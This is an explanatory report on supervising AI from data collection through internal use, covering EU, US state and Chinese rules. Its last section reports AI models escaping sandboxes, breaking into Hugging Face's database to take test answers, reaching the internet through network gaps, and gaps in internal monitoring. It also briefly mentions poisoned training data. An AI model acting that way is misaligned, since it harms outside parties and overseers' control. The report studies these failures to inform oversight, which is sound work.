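# Ongoing supervision of AI from data collection to updates: which stages need assessment, and by whom

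## The stages of AI development and who controls each

Supervision of artificial intelligence (AI) is the continuing oversight of AI systems, and of the organisations that make and use them, by a body that receives information over time and can demand changes. The European Union adopted a comprehensive AI law in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. Three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed narrower laws for the developers of the most capable models. Lawmakers in all these places faced the same difficulty. Several organisations build an AI system in stages, each of them sees only part of the work, and the system keeps changing after people have come to depend on it. A supervisor therefore has to choose which stages to examine and whom to hold to account for each.

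### A hiring tool from data to retirement

A hypothetical company sets out to make a general-purpose model, which people can use for many tasks and other companies can build products on. This company is the developer, or "provider" in EU law. In the data stage, its staff gather text from the web, buy more from data suppliers and discard what they do not want. In the training stage, a long computing run adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the text well, and shorter rounds of training then shape how it answers. During a period of internal use, only the developer's employees have the model. They write code with it and perhaps use it to help build the next one. At release, the developer lets outsiders download the model or use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines.

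A software vendor now licenses the model, writes instructions for it, connects it to a database of CVs, and perhaps fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on past hiring decisions. The vendor then sells the result as a tool that ranks job applicants. This stage is integration, and the vendor is the product builder. The use stage begins when a retailer buys the tool and its recruiters start phoning the people at the top of the list. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. An update follows some months later, when the developer releases a new version of the model and the vendor moves the tool onto it. The rankings may then change even though the retailer has done nothing.

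An AI system is retired when the developer switches off the old model, the vendor drops the product, or an authority intervenes. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the EU's legal definitions of recall and withdrawal. A recall takes the system back from deployers or disables it for them. A withdrawal stops a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. When a developer retires a model, it can also force an update further down the chain, because a vendor must replace the model its tool runs on.

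The data suppliers, developer, vendor and retailer make up the value chain. A modifier is anyone in the chain who changes a model or system after someone else has released it. The vendor is a modifier as well as a product builder because it fine-tunes the model, and the retailer would become a modifier if it retrained the tool on its own staff records.

The divisions between stages are partly a matter of convention. A 2022 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology listed seven stages: planning and design, collecting and processing data, building and training, verifying and validating, deployment, operation and monitoring, and use and its effects. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reproduces that list. The list does not include internal use, updates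 or retirement as separate stages. This section does, because a scheme built around release tends to leave them out.

Real AI value chains are more complicated than the hiring case. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, information systems professor Daniel Schnurr describes several. In one scenario, a cloud company hosts the model and sells access to it, so the vendor has a contract with the cloud company and possibly none with the model's developer. In another, the tool looks up documents from outside sources each time it answers, so the fine-tuned model stays fixed for months while those documents change daily. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, may also call a search engine as it works, and the search company may not know that its results are used in a decision about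 someone's job.

Control over the hiring tool is therefore split. The developer alone decides what goes into the training data, how its staff may use the unreleased model, and when to release it. The vendor decides what the tool counts as a good applicant. Only the retailer decides which vacancies to run through the tool and how far its recruiters may depart from the list. The vendor can choose when to update if both versions remain available, but the developer controls the timing if it switches off the old one.

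### Assessment, supervision and independence

An assessment is an examination at one point in time that ends in a finding, while supervision, as defined above, has no end point. In the EU's conformity assessment, for example, the provider of a system for a sensitive purpose such as hiring must show that the system meets the legal requirements before selling it. The work of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that oversees general-purpose models, is a fair example of supervision. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office has since August 2025 received information from the developers of the most advanced models and held technical "compliance dialogues" with them. Since August 2026 it has also been able, where dialogue fails, to request information and access to a model for testing,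 require measures to reduce risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

Researchers make a related distinction between audit and assurance, two terms borrowed from accounting. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), an audit looks mainly at a system's results, mostly after deployment, to find what is wrong. Assurance also examines the process that produced those results, takes place throughout the system's life, and aims at improvement. It is closer to supervision than an audit is, but it is not supervision, because an assurance professional invited by the company can recommend changes but cannot order them.

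Who reviews an AI system matters as much as how long the review continues. In an internal review, the company examines itself. An independent review uses an outside assessor with no stake in the result. Kim and colleagues note that insiders have a conflict of interest, while outsiders may not get the data they need. Their definition of "third-party" is looser than one might expect. It requires only that reviewers be outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so as worded, another department of the same company could qualify. They tried their method on two systems, a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and a tool for allocating housing help in a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. They present the results as early evidence, which seems right for such a small sample.

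A law can require an assessment without requiring an outside assessor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists the kinds of system for which outside bodies can gain approval as conformity assessors. Of the Act's listed sensitive uses, only biometric systems (those that recognise or categorise people by bodily traits, or read their emotions) appear there, so a vendor of hiring software, for example, assesses its own tool.

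### Three ways to time a check

A check can stand at a gate, recur on a calendar, or follow a defined event. Each has a characteristic weakness.

A gate is a point that a system may not pass until somebody has examined it, such as conformity assessment before sale. Gates give the assessor leverage because a company that wants to pass will usually hand over documents, but the assessor can examine only what exists at the time.

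A calendar check takes place at a fixed interval. Illinois has chosen this form for its yearly audits of frontier developers. Such a check catches slow change that nobody reported, but it can miss a sudden change for months. If an assessor examines the hiring tool every January, and an update in March starts to rank applicants lower for gaps in their work history, the tool will process ten months of applicants before anyone independent looks at it again.

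An event-based check avoids that delay if somebody notices and reports the event. The event may be an accident, a complaint, a change large enough to count legally as a substantial modification, or a model's training computation passing a set threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass such a threshold. Developers plan their computing before training starts, so the notice can fall due before the model exists. This trigger works well because the developer has to estimate the amount of computation anyway. A decline in a tool's fairness would be a far worse trigger, because a company would learn of it only by running the test it is meant to trigger.

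The three can be combined. In the same guidelines, the European Commission interprets the duty on developers of the most advanced models as continuous. It says they may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions". The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the Act on them.

### Four questions to ask of each stage

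Outside scrutiny costs money, slows work and can discourage suppliers. Schnurr warns that suppliers who find their information duties uncertain or excessive may stop selling to makers of sensitive systems, such as those used in medicine, where the loss would be large. The paper appeared in a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and such companies have an interest in light duties for suppliers, but the argument about incentives still holds. Requiring an outside assessor at every stage of every system would be unreasonable, and four questions help identify the stages that need one.

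Some stages of AI development can cause harm themselves, while others lead to harm only later. A tool that ranks job applicants harms no one while the vendor is building it, but it harms applicants once recruiters rely on it. Data collection can cause harm immediately, since a company can misuse people's personal information while gathering it, even if it never trains a model. Internal use can too, because a capable model with access to a company's systems can do damage there before any customer has seen it.

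Later checks can catch some problems from earlier stages. If the vendor trained its tool on a decade of decisions by managers who preferred men, a test of the finished rankings can reveal the skew, even to someone who never saw the data. Later checks are weaker when the evidence has not survived or the tester doesn't know what to look for. For example, if nobody recorded where the documents came from, no test of the finished model will reliably reconstruct their origins.

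The harder a step is to reverse, the more important it is to assess it beforehand. A developer that offers its model through an API can shut it off within the day, but one that has published the model for download cannot recall the copies. The retailer's tool falls between these cases. The retailer can correct it and rerun old applications, but other people have already filled the vacancies.

Of the four questions, people disagree most about who has the information and the power to act. Many commenters told the NTIA that developers should be held to account, since they make the decisive early choices and know things about their models that nobody else does. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, instead urged regulators to focus on the organisations that deploy algorithms, because these make "the most important decisions" about the effect on society. The NTIA accepted both arguments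 and concluded that responsibility should follow each party's role, and that developers should tell deployers what a system is for and deployers should report back what it actually does.

The hiring case suggests why neither camp is entirely right. If the new model version ranks older applicants lower, the retailer could notice from its applicants' data but cannot repair the model. The developer could repair it but has never heard of the retailer. The vendor can test the tool and switch versions but cannot see how the model came to behave as it does. A stage where one party has the information about a problem and another has the power to fix it is a good candidate for an outsider who can compel the first to inform the second. The case for an outsider is weaker where a single party has both and is harmed by its own mistakes.

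These questions interact, but they do not produce a score. If irreversible harm can occur at a stage, that stage needs scrutiny however good the later checks are. If a problem will cause no harm before a reliable later check, scrutiny can usually wait. Kim and colleagues point out that problems are typically easier and cheaper to fix when found early. This gives the company a strong reason to look early, but it does not by itself justify sending in an outsider, who might do more good at a later stage where the company has less reason to look.

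### Why one check before release is not enough

Checking a system just before release is useful because the system is complete, the public is not yet using it, and the developer still has strong reasons to cooperate. NTIA agreed that some models and systems should not be used until someone independent has evaluated them. But it is a mistake to assume the result holds for the system's whole life.

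A check on release day comes too late to prevent problems caused by data collection or by the company's in-house use of the model.

Job applicants deal with a vendor's hiring tool, which adds instructions, fine-tuning and document searches to a general-purpose model, so an assessor who examines only the model hasn't tested the system applicants will face. An assessor who examines the tool will have tested it on some set of applications, perhaps for office jobs, but a retailer may use it to pick night-shift warehouse staff. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued in its comment to the NTIA that audits before deployment may not capture how a system behaves in the setting where people use it.

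Better testing narrows this gap. ARC, another group that commented, argued that testing a model under the terms of its intended use is not enough, and that evaluators should be able to fine-tune the model themselves to see what others could turn it into. Evaluators with that access can anticipate some of what modifiers will do. But they can't test every product that customers will build, and at the release stage they have no applicants to observe.

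The last stage is updating the system. The European Commission defines a model broadly, to include the large first training run and everything its developer later does to it, before or after release. (Changes by other companies follow separate rules.) Under this definition, the developer's updates fall under a duty to assess and reduce risk for as long as the model is on offer, and don't have to pass a new check as a new model would. A developer therefore can't escape its duties by renaming version 4 as version 5, but much depends on how seriously it takes the continuing duty.

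### The laws that apply

The EU AI Act has two tracks. One is for high-risk systems, which are either AI systems for a sensitive purpose listed in the Act's Annex III or safety parts of products that other EU laws, listed in Annex I, already regulate. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. The Commission's more detailed page, *Employment*, describes a ranking tool almost identical to the vendor's. That tool counts as high-risk even though recruiters may override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. The Commission notes that such a tool could shut out candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before sale, and their providers must afterwards collect and review evidence of how they perform in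 use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring.

The other track is for general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

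Both tracks apply in the hiring example, with the developer answering to the Commission for the model and the vendor answering to a national market surveillance authority for the tool. If the developer had also built the ranking tool, the AI Office would generally supervise the tool too, because in 2026 the European Union gave it exclusive competence over systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. There are exceptions, particularly where a sector has its own supervisor. A retailer that puts its own brand on the tool or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties under the Act, as the European Commission's *Article 25* sets out.

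The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but that July the European Union postponed them to the dates below because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards are still late. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records two missed deadlines and only one published standard, on quality management.

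| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | California's frontier law |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's and Illinois's frontier laws |
| 2 August 2027 | EU duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
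| 2 December 2027 | EU high-risk rules for listed uses, including hiring |
| 1 January 2028 | Yearly independent audits in Illinois |
| 2 August 2028 | EU high-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

A vendor that lawfully sells the first copy of a system before 2 December 2027 may keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements until it makes a significant change to that design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030, so a private retailer could still be using an exempt ranking tool well into the 2030s. For some products, including machinery and civil aircraft, the sector's own legislation is to take up the Act's requirements, and the sector's own regulators apply them.

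The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of measures that developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. They may also prove compliance by other adequate means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code. According to the European Parliament note, following the Code does not create a presumption of compliance, whereas following an official standard would.

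The American state laws cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which statutes often define by the computing power used in training. All three laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. California signed its law in September 2025 and New York in December 2025, according to KPMG, and Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. The Illinois act defines catastrophic risk as mass casualties or property damage to which a model contributes, for example by helping to make weapons or by escaping its developer's control, so it does not help the retailer's rejected applicants.

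Illinois is the only one of the three to require an annual independent audit. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own published framework. An auditor can therefore report that a company broke its commitments, but has no obvious way to report that they were too weak. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit clause, but it was dropped from the bill during months of negotiation. *Show Your Work* says industry had heavy influence in those negotiations.

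## Collecting and preparing training data

The hiring tool was trained on two sets of data. The developer trained its general-purpose model on trillions of words, mostly from the web. The vendor then fine-tuned the model on, say, 100,000 old job applications and the decisions managers made on them. A small team could read a good part of the vendor's data in a few months, but nobody will read all of the developer's. The two datasets therefore need different checks, and EU law imposes a separate duty for each.

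### What an assessor can examine

An assessor can start by checking where the data came from and what right the company had to use it. Copyright holders in the EU can opt their works out of text and data mining (automated copying and analysis), and developers are supposed to respect this when they use crawlers (programs that collect web pages). If the pages contain personal information, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies too. On 8 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board opened a consultation on how that law treats large-scale scraping for generative AI, according to *Neural Network* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The vendor also faces a legal question, because people who sent in a CV in 2019 to apply for a job may never have agreed to its use in training software.

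The next step is to assess the labels, which are the answers the model learns to reproduce for each example. An assessor can read the labelling instructions, have a second person label a sample and count the disagreements. In the vendor's data, however, the label is whether the manager hired the applicant. Two people will agree on that, even though it is a poor measure of who would have done the job well.

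Whether data is representative depends on the people the system is for. Scans from a single hospital may represent that hospital's patients very well but tell an assessor little about patients elsewhere. The assessor needs breakdowns of both the data and the intended users. For a general-purpose model, a breakdown of intended users barely exists, since almost anyone may use it.

The assessor can also look for unlawful or harmful content, such as child sexual abuse images, leaked personal details, or text that somebody planted to change how the model behaves.

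Assessing training data is much easier with good records. *Data and AI governance* (Abhishek, Erickson and Bandopadhyay, 2025) proposes a framework that includes version control and detailed data sheets, so that a reviewer can trace each dataset to its origin. For example, if a vendor deletes all the rejected applications before the assessor arrives and keeps no count of who sent them, nobody can establish whether the remaining applications are skewed.

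### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

Article 10 of the AI Act governs the data used to develop high-risk systems and will apply to hiring tools from December 2027. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the duty has roughly three steps.

The provider must first attend to its design choices, the data's origin, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, and preparation such as labelling and cleaning. It must also state its assumptions about what the data measures. This last requirement is useful because the hiring vendor would have to state that it treats managers' past decisions as a measure of merit.

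The provider then judges whether it has enough suitable data, looks for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and takes measures against the biases it finds. It must also identify gaps in the data and work out how to fill them.

The data used to train and test a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. If a system involves no training, these requirements apply only to its testing data.

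Article 10 sets no sample size, error rate or pass mark, which is defensible because no single number would suit both a tool that ranks CVs and one that reads scans. But this leaves the provider to judge whether its data is "sufficiently representative". A hiring vendor assesses its own tool, so no outsider has to review that judgement before sale.

To check whether the tool disadvantages disabled applicants, the vendor must know which applicants are disabled, but EU law tightly restricts the use of such information. The Act always had an exception for providers of high-risk systems that need to check for bias. The 2026 amendments moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to the makers of other AI systems and models. Under this exception, a company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the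 data, record why it was necessary, let no other party have access, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

These conditions protect applicants' privacy, but two of them make outside review harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties excludes independent assessors, and the deletion rule removes the evidence before a later assessor can examine it. An assessor could still design the bias test and have the vendor's staff run it. Otherwise, the assessor has only the vendor's account of what it found.

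The vendor also cannot examine the trillions of words the developer used to train the general-purpose model underneath its tool. It can examine its own 100,000 applications, but for the developer's data it must rely on what the developer discloses.

### The EU's public summary of training content

Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the three-part form they must fill in.

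The first part describes the data as a whole and gives its types (text, images, audio, video), its languages, the date of the latest collection, and its size. For size, the developer only ticks one of three broad ranges. The top range for text is anything above 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The second part lists sources, in more or less detail depending on how secret the Commission thinks they may be:

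- **Public datasets.** The developer names each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type.
- **Licensed data.** The developer states only whether it has any, and of what type.
- **Other private datasets.** The developer names them if their use is already publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
- **Scraped web pages.** The developer names its crawlers, describes how they behave and when they ran, and lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
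- **User data and synthetic data.** The developer discloses whether it trained on its users' data, and which AI models generated any artificial training data.

In the third part, the developer explains how it respected copyright holders' reservations and removed illegal content.

Developers do not have to state on the form the proportions in which they mixed their sources, or list individual works. A novelist can learn from it that the developer scraped a site carrying her book, but not whether the book went into the model. Developers also do not have to report documents that a tool looks up while running, unless the model learns from them. The AI Office checks whether the developer has completed the form properly, and can fine it if not, but it does not check the data work by work. The duty sets no minimum quality for the data, so a developer could meet it by accurately describing a very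 poor dataset.

The European Commission applies the duty to open-source models too. Many developers were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026. In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. The number then rose quickly as enforcement approached. AIAL, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 on 7 August, five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

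The summaries often lack detail. On its own scale, AIAL gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, gets an A and an A+, which shows that a full summary is possible, though an open project has less to keep secret. Some omissions are clear without a grade. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no developer had listed the domains it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so a publisher could not work out which of its pages were in the data.

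The AI Office can ask developers for information that is not public. It sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner told the news site Euractiv that the Commission's questions covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

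### China's sampling rules

China has taken a more numerical approach. Its current standard for generative AI services is GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), in force since 1 November 2025. It mainly covers services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people.

Before collection, the company samples each proposed source, such as a web domain or a data supplier, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, it samples again and must drop any source above the same limit. It then filters all the remaining data.

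The company also needs documentation for each source. If it buys data, it needs a contract and the supplier's commitments on the data's origin, quality and safety, with supporting evidence, and it must review them. It needs people's consent to train on their personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information. It must train and test its annotators, and assign writing and reviewing labels to different people. At least one reviewer must approve each label meant to make the model safer.

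An appendix of reference methods then gives an assessor exact numbers:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Content, by hand | 4,000 items of each data type | 96% acceptable |
| Content, by software | 10% of each data type | 98% acceptable |
| Data the company collected itself | 1,000 items | A collection record for every item |
| Refusals by owners or individuals | 100 of the self-collected items | No item taken against an express refusal |
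| Open-source datasets | 10% of datasets | A licence followed, or authorisation, for every one |
| Purchased data | 10% of transaction records | Contract, supplier's commitments and proof of review for every one |
| Users' input | 10%, or 1,000 items | The user's authorisation for every item |

The pass rates measure compliance with Chinese content rules as much as safety. The list of 29 kinds of unacceptable content starts with incitement to subvert state power and also includes gender discrimination, breaches of intellectual property and invasions of privacy.

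The company can do the sampling itself, although the standard's issuers also offer the standard as a reference for authorities and third-party evaluators. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models. Still, the standard sets out a definite check that an outsider can repeat, which neither EU duty does.

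### What a sample of 4,000 can find

A hand check of 4,000 randomly chosen documents is enough to measure common faults in a collection of a billion, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the collection. If a share *p* of the documents is faulty and the assessor checks *n* documents at random, the standard error of the measured share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 4% and *n* at 4,000, this is about 0.31 percentage points. Doubling it gives the usual 95% margin, about 0.6 points either way.

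Reviewers can use the check to reliably distinguish a fairly clean collection from a dirtier one. A collection with 5% faulty items has only about a 1 in 500 chance of passing. At a minute per item, one person can finish the check in less than two weeks.

Random sampling can easily miss rare faults. Suppose 250 documents in a billion are harmful. Each draw has a 1 in 4 million chance of finding one, so a sample of 4,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including any. For a 95% chance, the assessor would need to read about 12 million documents, which at a minute each would take a hundred people a year.

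The software check examines far more documents. A 10% sample of the same billion documents would contain about 25 of the 250, but the software might not recognise them. Even if it did, the collection would pass, because the pass mark allows two million bad items in a sample of that size. These rare documents are a concern because Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that even small amounts of bad data can matter.

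The check for refusals has a similar weakness. If the company collected a billion documents itself and took 1% of them, or ten million, against the owners' express wishes, a sample of 100 would include none of those ten million about 37% of the time.

All these figures are valid only if the assessor samples at random from the data the company actually used, rather than from a cleaned copy or a selection made by the company. The need to ensure this is a better reason to use an outside assessor than the difficulty of the checking, which is mostly routine.

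### Reviewing the data or testing the model

The main reason to review data early is that its effects are hard to undo. Training spreads each document's influence across billions of numbers inside the model, so deleting the document afterwards does not change the model. The only sure way to remove that influence is to train again without the document. The vendor might have to repeat a few days of fine-tuning, while the developer could have to repeat a run that cost many millions. The case for early review is therefore strongest for the largest collections, which are also the hardest to review.

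Testing the finished model also cannot show whether a person consented to the use of her medical history, or whether a crawler collected a publisher's content after the publisher had refused.

There are also good arguments for testing the finished model instead. Nobody can read all the training data. Developers regard their sources and filtering methods as trade secrets, and the Commission designed its form partly to protect those secrets. A description of the data also predicts behaviour poorly, because later training can make a model built on the same web pages either helpful or reckless.

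The trade-secret argument is weaker for web text than developers suggest. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, from the European think tank Open Future, suggests that developers may be reluctant to admit that they all use much the same public material for the first, large training run. If that is right, a list of scraped domains would reveal little, and it would be more reasonable to protect how a company filters and mixes the material. But this similarity would also weaken the case for reviewing the web data, because a review would do little to explain why the developers' models behave differently.

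To assess a model's behaviour, evaluators should usually test the model before reviewing its training data. For bias, Abhishek and colleagues propose that the company test the model and, if it scores poorly, retrain it and review how the company chose its data. Screening the data cannot replace these tests. In October 2026 Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still leave a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

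But the tests also depend on data. Suppose the vendor sets aside a tenth of its old hiring decisions and measures how well the tool predicts them. If the managers preferred men, a tool that has learned to prefer men will score well. Comparing how the tool ranks men and women would expose the problem, but only if the test data includes enough women, and a group missing from the data can't be compared at all. Someone therefore has to check the test data before the results can be trusted. Article 10 sensibly covers testing data, but unfortunately the vendor may be the only one who checks it.

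### Which checks need an outsider

An independent assessor should check the test data and labels for high-risk systems. The task is small enough to do properly, the vendor benefits from an easy test, and a mistake would undermine the later assessment of the tool. The assessor should compare the test data with the people the tool is for and check whether the labels measure what the vendor assumes. EU law should require this assessment for hiring tools, but does not.

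Someone outside the developer also needs to assess whether the data was lawfully sourced, because the developer benefits from the data and the people who wrote it or appear in it cannot see what was taken. A public authority is better placed to do this than a private auditor, since it can compel answers and order a remedy. If a publisher complains, the authority can have the developer search its collection logs for that publisher's domain, which is far more likely to settle the complaint than checking 4,000 random documents. The AI Office does not check individual works under the summary duty, so much of this work will fall to data protection authorities and the courts.

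For most other matters, records are enough. Labelling instructions, annotators' training, cleaning steps, supplier contracts and dataset versions can stay with the company until a complaint or a failed test gives someone a reason to examine them. The company can also run the routine checks for common bad content itself, if it keeps the results and an outsider can repeat the checks. The company must make the records as it does the work, and they should include a digital fingerprint of each dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An assessor can then confirm, even two years later, that the files provided are the ones the company recorded at the time.

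If only a few documents have been planted in the training data, an outsider's random sample will almost never include them, and the record of where they came from may look ordinary. The company therefore has to limit who can add data and search for known kinds of tampering, and assessors have to look for the effects in the finished model.

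## Training and internal use before release

A frontier developer works with a new model for months before any customer does. Its engineers train the model in rounds, test it between rounds, and then start using it in their own jobs. The hiring vendor and the retailer probably don't know yet that the model exists, but it can already harm people outside the company.

### How an unreleased model can do damage

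Someone may steal the model before its release. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and pass on copies that the developer cannot recall. Unreleased models are tempting targets because they are often stronger than anything on the market.

A model may also escape its sandbox, the isolated computing environment where developers test unproven models. A sandbox limits the files, tools and networks a model can reach. A model that works on a task for hours will try many approaches, and one of them may lead through a gap in the sandbox. The model can do this without aiming to escape, simply because the gap helps it finish the task.

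Once employees use the model for real work, they deliberately give it wide access. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026), a model at this stage at OpenAI can access the internet, the staff's Slack messages, and the company's source code and internal infrastructure. Such a model could send confidential files to the wrong address or break the systems it is maintaining. It may also help build its successor, and its mistakes in that work could persist in the new model.

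Most narrow systems, such as the hiring tool, pose much less danger at this stage. Systems that control machines are an exception, since a company that tests driving software on public roads puts other road users at risk before it sells any cars. But the argument about supervision before release is mostly about frontier models, and some evidence relevant to it emerged in 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

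In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI (2026) traced the intrusion to an internal test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had left off the filters that stop customers from using its models for attacks, and had made the models less likely to refuse. The main remaining barrier was the sandbox. The models got through it, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production database to take the answers to the test.

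OpenAI did have oversight at the time. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of its leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, executives accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. These bodies deal with policy and major decisions. Detecting that a particular test has gone wrong depends on monitoring, which was incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring concentrated on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier runs of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for the result), and did not cover every run in which a model had tools. METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps, including unmonitored training runs (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent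 Monitoring Systems*, October 2026).

日本時事新聞 reports that an internal service the models had misused broke down on 4 July, and that OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. OpenAI's security staff noticed the unusual activity themselves, but by the time they contacted Hugging Face, its staff had already detected the intruder and stopped it on their own systems. OpenAI publicly named its models as the cause on 21 July. The security firm CrowdStrike helped with the investigation, and METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined how the models had behaved.

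No check at release could have prevented this damage, because it happened during development and the model mainly responsible would never have come up for release. More testing would not necessarily have helped, because the models escaped during a test. Evaluators have to remove some of a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it can be, so testing for dangerous abilities is among the riskiest things a developer does and needs the strongest containment.

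Other cases came to light that summer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, during limited use by staff, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that its pre-release tests had not caught. The model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from the failures. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during testing, though they did not break out of a sandbox. Someone had given them internet access by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

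The case of the long-task model also supports internal use. A small group of employees found faults that the tests had missed, which is much better than customers finding them. If a rule made internal use very difficult, the public would find such faults instead.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI twice stopped training some of its models in the months around these disclosures. On 18 August it announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while staff strengthened the research environments and extended the monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. The reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level of cyberattack ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level the framework requires safeguards during development, whether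 or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI estimated that the extra monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored activity.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network controls and sent a question to a public chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff stopped the run only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

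OpenAI explained that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Writing one was useful here because a single event plainly contradicted a written assumption, and the company could not easily explain the contradiction away.

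The slow response is more worrying than the escape. In August OpenAI had described a rule that when a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the September alert fell under that rule, staff overran the limit by about two hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That speed is of little use if staff take two hours to give the order, but OpenAI has also made the stop automatic for at least one kind of breach, when monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

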